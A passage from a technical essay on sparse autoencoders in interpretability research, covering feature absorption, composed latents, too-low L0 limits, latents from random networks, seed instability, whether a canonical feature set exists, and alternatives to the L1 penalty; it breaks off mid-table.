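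It seems unfair to blame the SAE for this, because the network would produce the same vector if the strengths really were 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No method could tell the two cases apart from the vector alone. A second example does show a fault in the SAE. Three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, and their features have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0, which does not rebuild the vector. A search for the sparsest exact code would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0. A better encoder would therefore have found the second feature, but not the third, which the network's compression had already hidden.

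SAEs can do well on artificial data that suits them. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with 512 features in 256 dimensions, where about five features were active at a time. With enough latents and a sparsity penalty that was neither too weak nor too strong, the SAEs recovered the feature directions almost perfectly.

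### How a general latent falls silent

Some features occur only alongside a more general one. The token "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" never occurs without the feature for "starts with S". This breaks the assumption that, for any two features, each sometimes occurs without the other.

Let $p$ be the direction of the general feature and $c$ the direction of the specific one. They are perpendicular and have length one, and both features have strength 1 when active. The activation vector is $p$ for an ordinary word starting with S and $p + c$ for "short". Two dictionaries rebuild both vectors exactly:

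| Activation vector | Dictionary $\{p,\ c\}$ | Dictionary $\{p,\ (p+c)/\sqrt{2}\}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $p$ (another word with S) | General latent at 1. L0 = 1, L1 = 1 | General latent at 1. L0 = 1, L1 = 1 |
| $p + c$ ("short") | Both latents at 1. L0 = 2, L1 = 2 | Specific latent at 1.41, general latent silent. L0 = 1, L1 = 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so it scores better on the training objective. But its general latent now means "starts with S, except for 'short'", and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it would probably not notice the exception. This effect, called feature absorption, differs from feature splitting, where narrower latents replace a general one, as when latents for commas, full stops and question marks replace one for punctuation.

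An ordinary encoder can implement the second dictionary. The detector $p - c$ gives 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$, while $\sqrt{2}\,c$ gives 0 and 1.41. Training can also get there gradually. If the specific latent's direction is $c + sp$, rescaled to length one, then the general latent only has to supply the remaining $1 - s$, and the total activation on "short" is

$$\sqrt{1 + s^2} + 1 - s.$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $s$ goes from 0 to 1, so an SAE that starts with the correct dictionary will drift away from it.

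Absorption would work less well if the specific feature sometimes occurred alone, because the second dictionary cannot rebuild $c$. It would have to subtract $p$, and latents cannot be negative. The same problem arises if the specific feature is sometimes stronger than the general one. To rebuild $p + 2c$, the specific latent would have to contribute $2p$ along with $2c$, and the dictionary cannot subtract the extra $p$.

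In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin et al. (2024) proved that absorption lowers the loss in a setting like this one, and trained an SAE on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE learned all four correctly. When the second occurred only alongside the first, the first latent stopped firing when both were active, and the second latent's direction became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two latents were unaffected. The features were not in superposition, so crowding did not cause the absorption.

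### Absorption in language models

Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using a large public collection of SAEs. Spelling was a convenient test because the first letter of a token is unambiguous. They trained linear probes to predict the first letter from the activation vector, compared each probe with the latent that best matched it, and found that no SAE did as well as the probes.

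In one SAE, the best latent for "starts with S" had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of a latent's firings that are correct with the share of true cases on which it fires. This latent did not fire on "short", although a probe classified the token correctly and the model could spell it. A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

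Ablation confirmed that the model was using this contribution. Ablating the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for the letter S far more than ablating any other latent did. The effect was no longer significant when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they had trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably understates the problem because it counts a case only if the main latents don't fire at all and one other latent has a dominant effect. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma, by which point attention has moved the spelling information to another token. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing SAEs, instead checks whether the main latents account for all of the activation vector's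 component along the probe direction, so it can also detect a latent that fires too weakly.

Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. In their theory, a sufficiently large dictionary has latents that fire on the general feature and latents that fire on each specific one. This is possible partly because they assume the dictionary is allowed to use as many active latents as there are active features, so it gains nothing by merging two into one. They also assume that specific features may be stronger than general ones, which prevents the kind of absorption in the table.

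They tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. With 512 latents, one latent caught texts starting with "a", including 96% of those starting with "ab" and 99% of those starting with "as". With 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent caught only 24% and 39%. The new latent for "ab" had a direction of roughly 0.85 times "ab" plus 0.36 times "a", much as the worked example predicts. In still larger dictionaries, the latent for "a" recovered.

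The larger dictionaries also had more active latents, 128 instead of 32. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too tight a limit was the main cause. Chanin and colleagues had concluded that changing the size or sparsity would not be enough to eliminate absorption. The two results are not directly comparable, because average F1 can improve while some absorption remains, and a vector for a whole text may behave differently from one for a token inside a language model.

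### Red triangles

Sparsity can also merge independent features into one latent. Suppose each input has one colour and one shape. A dictionary with separate latents for "red" and "triangle" needs both to represent a red triangle, while a dictionary with a "red triangle" latent needs only that one. If both features have strength 1 and perpendicular directions, merging them reduces the L1 total from 2 to 1.41, as in absorption.

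In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of a small network with four features, two colours and two shapes. The network stored these in two dimensions, with the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of the other. The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals, which stand for combinations such as "red triangle".

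Readers objected that the supposed true features were not really in the data. In the first version, colour and shape always had equal strength, so every activation vector lay on a diagonal and the combinations were a perfectly good description. Evan Anders agreed. The second version is harder to dismiss, because the two strengths, $a$ and $b$, varied independently between 0 and 1. Separate latents for colour and shape need a total activation of $a + b$, which averages 1. The diagonal latents need $\sqrt{2}\max(a, b)$, which averages 0.94, so their total is still slightly lower on average, even though most inputs now need two of them.

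Anders and colleagues also tried data in which 75% of inputs had only a colour or only a shape. SAEs found the original features more often, but not reliably. The L1 penalty cannot fully explain these failures, because the same calculation gives a lower average penalty for the original features (0.63) than for the diagonals (0.77). The failures look more like training getting stuck, which one commenter had already suspected from the first results.

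The example also favours joined latents to an unusual degree, because two colours and two shapes make four combinations, the same as the number of features. A hundred colours and a hundred shapes would make 10,000 combinations but only 200 features, and few dictionaries would have room for a latent for each combination. Joining is a greater risk for particular pairs of features that nearly always occur together.

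### Too few active latents

In absorption, the reconstruction stays perfect while the code becomes sparser. An SAE whose fixed limit on active latents is too low can improve its reconstruction by learning the wrong directions.

Suppose two perpendicular features $a$ and $b$ each have strength 1, and an SAE may use only one latent per input. On an input with both features, the correct dictionary has to leave one out, which gives a squared error of 1. Tilting the direction for $b$ slightly towards $a$, to $b + 0.1a$ rescaled to length one, lowers this error to 0.80 and raises the error on inputs with $b$ alone from 0 to only 0.01. The tilt therefore reduces the average error even if $b$ occurs with $a$ only about a twentieth as often as it occurs alone, and a smaller tilt would do so even if they occurred together less often.

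Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, proved a general version of this. When the limit is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from that dictionary wherever it starts. Training mixes features together, with a positive sign if they tend to occur together and a negative sign if they tend not to. For example, a latent for French poetry might have a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter.

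In one of their experiments, 50 perpendicular features lay in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned them all. With an L0 of 5, it mixed features together but had a lower error (2.73) than the correct dictionary under the same limit (4.88). An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct. The starting L0 mattered too. SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and decreased to 11 learned the right features, while those that started at 2 and increased to 11 never fully recovered.

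This is a problem for the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and prefer the design with the lower error at each L0. At an L0 of 5, that comparison would reject a perfect dictionary. *MetaSAEs* (2026) gives an example from a real model, GPT-2 large. Two SAEs both had an L0 of 64, but one had an extra penalty on latents that break down into simpler parts. That SAE's latents scored better for interpretability, but its reconstruction error was 9.3% higher.

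Sparsity cannot be the goal in itself. A dictionary with one latent for every vector in the training data would have an L0 of 1 and no reconstruction error, but each latent would mean only "this particular input". Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) raise this case in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many groups, and conclude that sparsity is not a good proxy for interpretability. They suggest that the length of the whole description might be a better target, since a huge dictionary would make the description longer.

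### Latents from networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights to test whether a network has learned the meanings of the latents when a sparse code produces latents with clear meanings.

They used the Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs with 32 active latents on the residual stream at various layers. Each trained model had four counterparts:

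- The model as it was before any training.
- The model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance.
- The same, but with the trained token embeddings (the vectors that stand for tokens at the input) and output matrix left in place.
- A control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a token had no consistent vector.

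Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each of 100 latents per SAE, then used it to judge whether the highlighted tokens in a passage were ones on which the latent fires. In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models largely overlapped, while the control was close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and randomised models. The randomised versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that shuffling the weights of a one-layer transformer made its latents worse.

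Latents from the randomised models tended to fire on one token or a few. One fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider range of tokens, and some of these still had good explanations. The randomised models had no latents like that, a difference that an average score does not show.

A random network can yield such latents because its input is already sparse. Each token has its own vector, and most tokens are rare. If $x = Dz$ for a sparse list $z$, multiplying by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of new directions weighted by the same sparse list. Nonlinear layers complicate this, but Heap and colleagues found that small random networks tended to preserve sparse structure, and perhaps add to it.

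Good average scores therefore do not show that an SAE has found anything the network learned. Nor do they show that it hasn't, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may find more in trained models. The result is consistent with the idea that sparse codes yield single meanings, since a latent for "Stark" has a very clear meaning. But a latent can have a clear meaning without the network using it. A random network carries information about which token it received but does nothing useful with it. To show that a latent matters to the network, researchers still need interventions like the one on "short".

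### People judging images

Most of these scores come from language models, but Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) asked people in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*. They recruited 481 participants for three experiments on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, and 392 completed them successfully.

Each participant judged either neurons or directions from a learned dictionary. On each trial they saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or direction and nine that did not, and chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

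| Experiment | Neurons | Dictionary directions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, with contrasting images from similar categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with contrasting images from similar categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

In the first experiment, participants could sometimes choose correctly just by noticing that one group contained animals and the other did not. The second experiment controlled for this, and the gap in accuracy between dictionary directions and neurons widened. Accuracy for dictionary directions was also higher in deeper layers, while accuracy for neurons showed no clear trend.

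This is better evidence than a single author's ratings, and it favours learned directions over neurons, but it is much weaker evidence about sparsity. The dictionary came from non-negative matrix factorisation, which forbids negative numbers and tends to give sparse results without any penalty for activity. Colin and colleagues chose it over SAEs partly because it is more stable. They also learned a separate dictionary of ten directions for each neuron, from the 300 images that activated it most, and tested the direction that was most often the strongest on those images. An SAE has the harder task of describing a whole layer at once.

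The gap of four to nine percentage points is also small compared with the gap in Bricken and colleagues' ratings. People could usually tell what these neurons responded to.

### A fact about features or a training objective

The examples of absorption and of too low an L0 all start with sparse features, yet a different dictionary can still score better on the objective. This refutes the rule that a sparser code is better at equal reconstruction, but it is consistent with the claim that few features are active at once.

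In Lakatos's terms, that rule belongs in the protective belt, and researchers have been revising it. Matryoshka SAEs, for instance, train nested dictionaries of different sizes together to preserve general latents. Some revisions have also led to new predictions. Peng and colleagues' theory implied that general latents lost in medium-sized dictionaries should return in larger ones, and some did. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reasoned that mixing makes dictionary directions more alike, so the correct L0 should be the one at which the directions are least alike. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which small sets of latents were best at detecting known concepts.

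They also concluded that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. If they are right, more features are active on each token than researchers had assumed, though still a tiny fraction of a large dictionary.

The claim that features are in fact sparse is harder to test. One approach is to test whether a few latents can rebuild real activation vectors better than they rebuild noise. In Heap and colleagues' experiments they usually could, by a wide margin. But the same was true of the randomised models, so the sparsity could come from the text rather than from anything the network had learned. Heap and colleagues also point out that useful concepts are not rare in every domain. In chess, a knight fork may matter to a player without being unusual.

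The clearest counterexample would be a feature that the network uses on most tokens. There are hints that such directions exist. In the study of massive activations, letting the largest principal component bypass the SAE reduced the damage from splicing, as one would expect if an SAE handles a constantly active direction badly. That fix drops sparsity for only one direction. A few exceptions of this kind would not weaken the programme much, but it would be in difficulty if a large share of the features that matter were active most of the time.

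## Whether there is one correct set of features

Researchers often say that an SAE finds "the model's features". This assumes that the network has a definite list of features and that a large enough, well enough trained SAE would converge on it. Papers rarely state these assumptions outright. Even if the list exists, SAEs might be unable to find it.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) defines such a list more exactly. It calls a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no alternative versions), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

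Researchers can find and edit a single latent without assuming that there is one correct set of features. But saying that a network has three features for deception, or none, only makes sense if there is a fact about how its activity divides into features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that some early hopes for SAEs seem to presuppose a single objective decomposition, such as the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check that it would never lie.

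### Why the other commitments do not guarantee it

Additive decomposition requires activation vectors to be sums of feature directions, but the same vectors can also be written as sums of other directions. Superposition increases the number of possible decompositions, and sparsity rules out most of them. Even if a sparse decomposition exists, it may not be the only one.

Suppose a network represents three features as unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. At most two are active at a time, and their strengths vary so that the resulting activation vectors point in every direction equally often. If all three directions are turned by 30 degrees, every vector in the plane still lies between two of them, so the turned dictionary also reconstructs everything exactly with at most two latents. By symmetry, its average L1 norm is the same too. The activation vectors therefore give no reason to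 prefer either dictionary, yet the two describe individual tokens differently. For example, where the network combined its first feature at strength 1.15 with its second at 0.58, the turned dictionary has a single latent at strength 1.

Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data do not determine the features. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls identifiability a persistent problem for SAEs, because feature directions in language models probably overlap too much for the classical guarantees to apply.

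*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as the amount of data grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of it will converge on the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof depends on a separate assumption that all the best solutions contain the same features. Good reconstruction does not guarantee that SAEs share features. On Gemma 2 2B, the paper's SAEs reconstructed activation vectors nearly as well after 5 million tokens as after 500 million, but only 2% of the latents had a strict match in the SAE trained on more data. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

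### Training the same SAE twice

If dictionaries converge on a definite list, the random numbers that start the training (the seed) should make little difference. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using different seeds but the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so they used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once for the encoder's detectors and once for the decoder's directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. (Identical directions have a cosine similarity of 1, perpendicular ones 0.)

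The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, each with 131,072 latents, shared 30%. The unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were clearly meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. It had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with the latent it was paired with in the other SAE.

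Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss function, which has many local optima where training can settle. If that is the whole explanation, there could still be a best dictionary that training usually misses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied which latents fail to reappear when only the seed changes. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a latent with a similar direction. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% were stable and 10% unstable.

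The unstable latents mattered much less to the network. They fired less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues removed four of them for every stable latent to make the comparison fair. Removing stable latents still did far more damage to both the reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable latents and 11% of the stable ones. Stable latents more often stood for phrases, grammatical roles and broad groups of meanings.

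The directions of unstable latents were also less arbitrary than their failure to reappear suggests. They were concentrated in a smaller part of the activation space, and the part found with one seed fitted the unstable latents from another seed almost as well as its own. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE picks different axes for the same part of the space, as in the example of the three turned directions.

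They showed that this can happen using artificial data. The data had 32 dimensions and was built from 80 features with unrelated directions and 20 that shared a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly whatever the seed, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 the region is much larger than a plane, with roughly 60% as many dimensions as the whole space by their measure, compared with 80% for the stable latents. They do not claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

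More training did not remove the instability. The unstable share fell at first, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

How large the problem looks depends heavily on the SAE:

| Study | Trained on | Latents | Means of sparsity | Latents with a match under another seed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2 | 3,072 | L1 penalty | 94% |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 4,096 | Fixed number active | 87% |
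| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Fixed number active | 75% on average |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini embeddings | 32,768 | Fixed number active | 54.5% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Fixed number active | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,072 | Fixed number active | 30% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and decoder to match, while the others compared decoder directions. But within a single model, Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow and that an L1 penalty makes SAEs more stable. These findings help explain why earlier work with smaller dictionaries and an L1 penalty, such as *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that the seed made little difference.

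Agreement between runs does not prove that the features are correct. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable latents, but they explained 83% of the variance, while SAEs with a similar number of active latents and no such penalty explained 89%. A training objective can also produce the same error in every run, as can happen with absorption.

Another of their results is better evidence that stable latents reflect something the network has learned. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although many latents still received high interpretability scores. Reproducibility therefore distinguished the trained network from the untrained one, which Heap and colleagues had found average interpretability scores often fail to do.

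### Dictionaries of different sizes

Changing the size of the dictionary raises a different difficulty for the idea of a definite list. In one example of feature splitting, Bricken and colleagues found a single latent for base64 in a smaller dictionary but three in a larger one, for letters, digits and encoded text. This could be harmless if the network has both general and specific features and a small dictionary only has room for the general ones.

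But splitting can also happen when there are no more features to find, because extra latents can still lower the loss. Shi and colleagues describe an example by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues in which the data form two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so there are only two true features. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieves a lower loss (reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty) than the best dictionary of two latents, over a wide range of penalty strengths.

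To find out what larger SAEs add, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent reduced the reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error increased, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the new latent had to replace existing ones. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in the smallest SAE, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding all 657 to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

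This shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, as anyone who believes in a long list of features would expect. The latents that could replace existing ones are harder to reconcile with this view, because some resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once. Leask and colleagues suspected that these were combinations, like the "red triangle" latents in the toy network with two colours and two shapes.

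To test this, they trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked out the right original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE about the same size as the meta-SAE.

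These results make it hard to treat a larger dictionary as just a more complete list of atoms. But they don't show that the Einstein latent is only a combination of parts. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, and the rest may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues also didn't test how GPT-2 uses the SAE directions they decomposed. A network could use both a whole direction and its parts, as in Bushnaq's example of the elephant.

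### The atomic theory and its predictions

Peng and colleagues defend the idea of a definite list of features with what they call the atomic theory. Their uniqueness theorem assumes the theory's postulate, which is that every activation vector is exactly a sparse sum of feature directions and that no small group of directions nearly cancels. This rules out the three directions in a plane, because they add up to zero.

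If the data also contain every combination of features that the limit on active features allows, then any dictionary that describes the vectors exactly, with the same number of latents and the same limit, must be the same dictionary, except possibly for the order of its latents.

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word is efficient until the person needs to describe a tree on its own. Then they need a second word, such as "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk part of the first, and separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better.

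The theorem does not show that networks satisfy the postulate. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a reader might doubt the postulate because the theorem's conclusion is so strong. The assumption about combinations is especially hard to satisfy, because many combinations of concepts never occur in text.

Even with the postulate, the directions are not quite unique when one feature occurs only alongside another. If a general feature has direction $p$ and strength $s$, and a specific one has direction $c$ and strength $t$, then for any $\lambda \geq 0$

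$$s\,p + t\,c = (s + \lambda t)\,p + t\,(c - \lambda p)$$

The right-hand side is a different description, with a new direction for the specific feature and a new strength for the general one, but each latent still fires on exactly the same inputs. In such cases the theory determines when a feature is active but not which direction represents it. The direction matters to researchers who want to ablate the feature or steer with it.

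Peng and colleagues call their result for dictionaries that are too small the recovery principle. It implies that a larger dictionary should keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. That would reconcile a definite list with much of the variation between SAEs, and it leads to three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
2. SAEs trained on different data should share latents for the features that are common in both.
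3. Large enough dictionaries should contain latents for general features and for the specific features beneath them.

Peng and colleagues compared their SAEs of different sizes for two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. In the dictionaries with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% of those for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries, at the same threshold of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. When they compared latents by the texts that activate them instead of by their directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%.

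Chance cannot explain these matches, since two random directions in 3,072 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. The result depends somewhat on sparsity. When Peng and colleagues allowed these dictionaries 128 active latents instead of 32, the share matched in every larger dictionary fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron.

In the Gemini dictionary with 32,768 latents, 48.5% of the latents had matches in both larger dictionaries. In the seed experiment, only 54.5% had a match in a dictionary of the same size trained with another seed. So most of the disagreement between sizes may be the ordinary disagreement between training runs. That supports the first prediction, but about half of this dictionary still lacks reliable counterparts. The recovery principle allows for this, since it guarantees recovery of only the common features.

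For the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, which also finds directions in data but does not look for sparse ones, gave a median overlap of 1% and a maximum of 15%, so it is unlikely that similar data alone produced the matches. However, one of the five collections contained the other four, and only two of the ten possible pairs had no datasets in common, so those two pairs are the fairest test.

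The evidence also supported the third prediction. The latent for texts starting with "a" reappeared in larger dictionaries. Peng and colleagues tested categories of places and species as well. At every level, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera, the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents had the best average detection scores.

Peng and colleagues explain splitting in almost the reverse way to Leask and colleagues. Leask and colleagues broke down latents from a large dictionary into parts that resembled latents from small ones, while Peng and colleagues broke down latents from smaller dictionaries into latents from their largest, which they treated as stand-ins for atoms. One latent in the dictionary of 4,096 latents fired on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and larger dictionaries had separate latents for each. They call such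 mixtures molecules.

A decomposition alone cannot show which account is right, because directions from either dictionary can be approximate sums of directions from the other. But if large dictionaries consist mostly of combinations, latents for related things should have similar directions, since they share parts, whereas the similarity should shrink if the dictionaries consist of atoms. Among the Gemini latents that best detected words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 with 32,768 latents to 0.008 with 131,072.

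This evidence favours the atomic account, at least for spelling. Peng and colleagues attribute many of the combinations that others have found to too tight a limit on the number of active latents. This explanation could apply to Leask and colleagues' SAEs, which used about 40 active latents whether the dictionary had 3,072 latents or 98,304.

### What a test on a generative model would need

Embedding models are a favourable case for the theory. Their developers train them to give related texts similar vectors, so the models need to represent what a text is about. A vector inside a generative language model also has to represent grammar, position in the text and intermediate results. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

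Such a test would need SAEs of many sizes trained on the same layer, with the number of active latents tuned separately for each size. If that number stayed fixed, a failure could always be due to setting it too low. Training several SAEs of each size with different random seeds would show how much disagreement comes from the seed alone. Testing the second prediction would require collections of text that do not overlap. A copy of the model with random weights would show how much agreement comes from the text rather than from what the model has learned.

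Researchers would also have to ablate latents. If the latents that appear at every dictionary size are the network's own variables, ablating them should change its predictions more than ablating others that fire equally often. Gerasimov and colleagues ran a partial version of this test on GPT-2, using several seeds, a random network and ablations. But they did not test the theory's first prediction, which concerns individual latents tracked through ever larger dictionaries with a looser limit on activity.

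### Core commitment or dispensable addition

There are good reasons to count the assumption that one correct set of features exists as part of the hard core. It gives a clear meaning to the claim that an SAE has discovered something, and it justified training ever larger dictionaries. Without it, a researcher who finds a latent for deception in one dictionary but not in another has no obvious way to say which dictionary is right.

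The reasons against including uniqueness in the hard core are stronger. Neither paper from autumn 2023 uses uniqueness as a premise. Researchers can train an SAE and test its latents by intervention in the same way whether or not other dictionaries would work equally well.

Some researchers have also given up the commitment to one correct set of features without leaving the programme. Leask and colleagues concluded that dictionary size is a subjective choice and advised people to pick the size that suits their task. Within weeks, two of them, Bart Bussmann and Neel Nanda, published a new kind of SAE with other colleagues. If uniqueness were in the hard core, we would expect them to have stopped working on SAEs or to have faced objections that they had left the programme.

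Uniqueness is therefore not essential to the core, and the doubtful entry in the table of commitments can move out of it. Giving up uniqueness means giving up part of the postulate, since uniqueness follows from the postulate and the assumption about combinations. But a small change is enough. For example, a researcher can hold that activation vectors are only approximately sparse sums, or that some features are packed into a few shared dimensions.

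Researchers would find it much harder to give up the weaker claim that a substantial share of latents reappear across training runs because of something the network has learned. If separate runs had nothing in common, a latent would be evidence of little beyond its own training run. The evidence so far favors this weaker claim. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about half of the latents reappeared in nearly every run. A new dictionary built by pooling such latents from several runs reconstructed GPT-2's activation vectors almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

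## Revisable choices: penalty, dictionary size, layer and training data

Training an SAE requires choosing a way of enforcing sparsity, a dictionary size, a body of text, and a place in the network to take activations from. When results disappointed researchers, they usually changed one of these choices and kept the rest of the method, as Lakatos expected researchers to do with a programme's protective belt. But a choice belongs in the belt only if researchers can change it without changing their claims about features, and it is not obvious that all four choices meet this condition.

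### The L1 penalty and its replacements

Bricken and colleagues combined a ReLU encoder with an L1 penalty, which pulls latents below their right values even when the dictionary is perfect. To see by how much, suppose a single feature has strength $a$, and the SAE has a latent with exactly the right direction and value $z$. Training then minimises

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$$

Setting the derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, to zero gives $z = a - \lambda/2$. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss is lowest at $z = 0.9$, where it is 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct value of 1. The penalty lowers every active latent by the same 0.1, so a feature of strength 0.2 is halved to 0.1, and one weaker than 0.1 is set to zero.

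Researchers call this shrinkage. Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing feature suppression in SAEs*, measured it in Pythia-70M. In every layer but the last, the reconstructions averaged less than 90% of the original vectors' length. They then gave each latent a scaling factor and retrained the decoder without the penalty. They left the encoder unchanged, so the same latents fired on the same tokens. This removed 24% of the rise in perplexity that the SAEs had caused, so shrinkage explained part of the damage but probably not most of it. Latents that fired often also needed more correction than rare ones, which contradicted the derivation, since it implies that a feature's frequency should not matter.

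Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, pointed out that an encoder does two things. It detects which features are present and estimates how strong they are, and only detection needs a sparsity penalty. Their Gated SAE computes a detection score $g_i$ and a separate estimate of strength $m_i$ for each latent:

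$$z_i = \begin{cases} m_i & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Gated SAEs apply the L1 penalty only to the positive detection scores. An extra loss term trains the detector to pick useful latents by rewarding scores that could reconstruct the vector by themselves. In Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B and a one-layer model, shrinkage largely disappeared, and Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as standard SAEs for a similar reconstruction.

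In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) replaced the ReLU with a JumpReLU, which sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. They also penalised L0, the number of active latents, instead of L1. L0 is awkward to train with because a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change the number of active latents on a given token, so a single token doesn't show which way to move the threshold. The average number over many tokens does change smoothly, and the researchers estimated its rate of change from values close to the threshold.

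A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. OpenAI researchers used this design in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*.

To compare these designs, suppose the detectors for three latents return 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2 on one token and 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2 on another. Assume also that any value below 0.4 is interference from other features.

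| Encoder | Output for 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 | Output for 1.0, 0.8, 0.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
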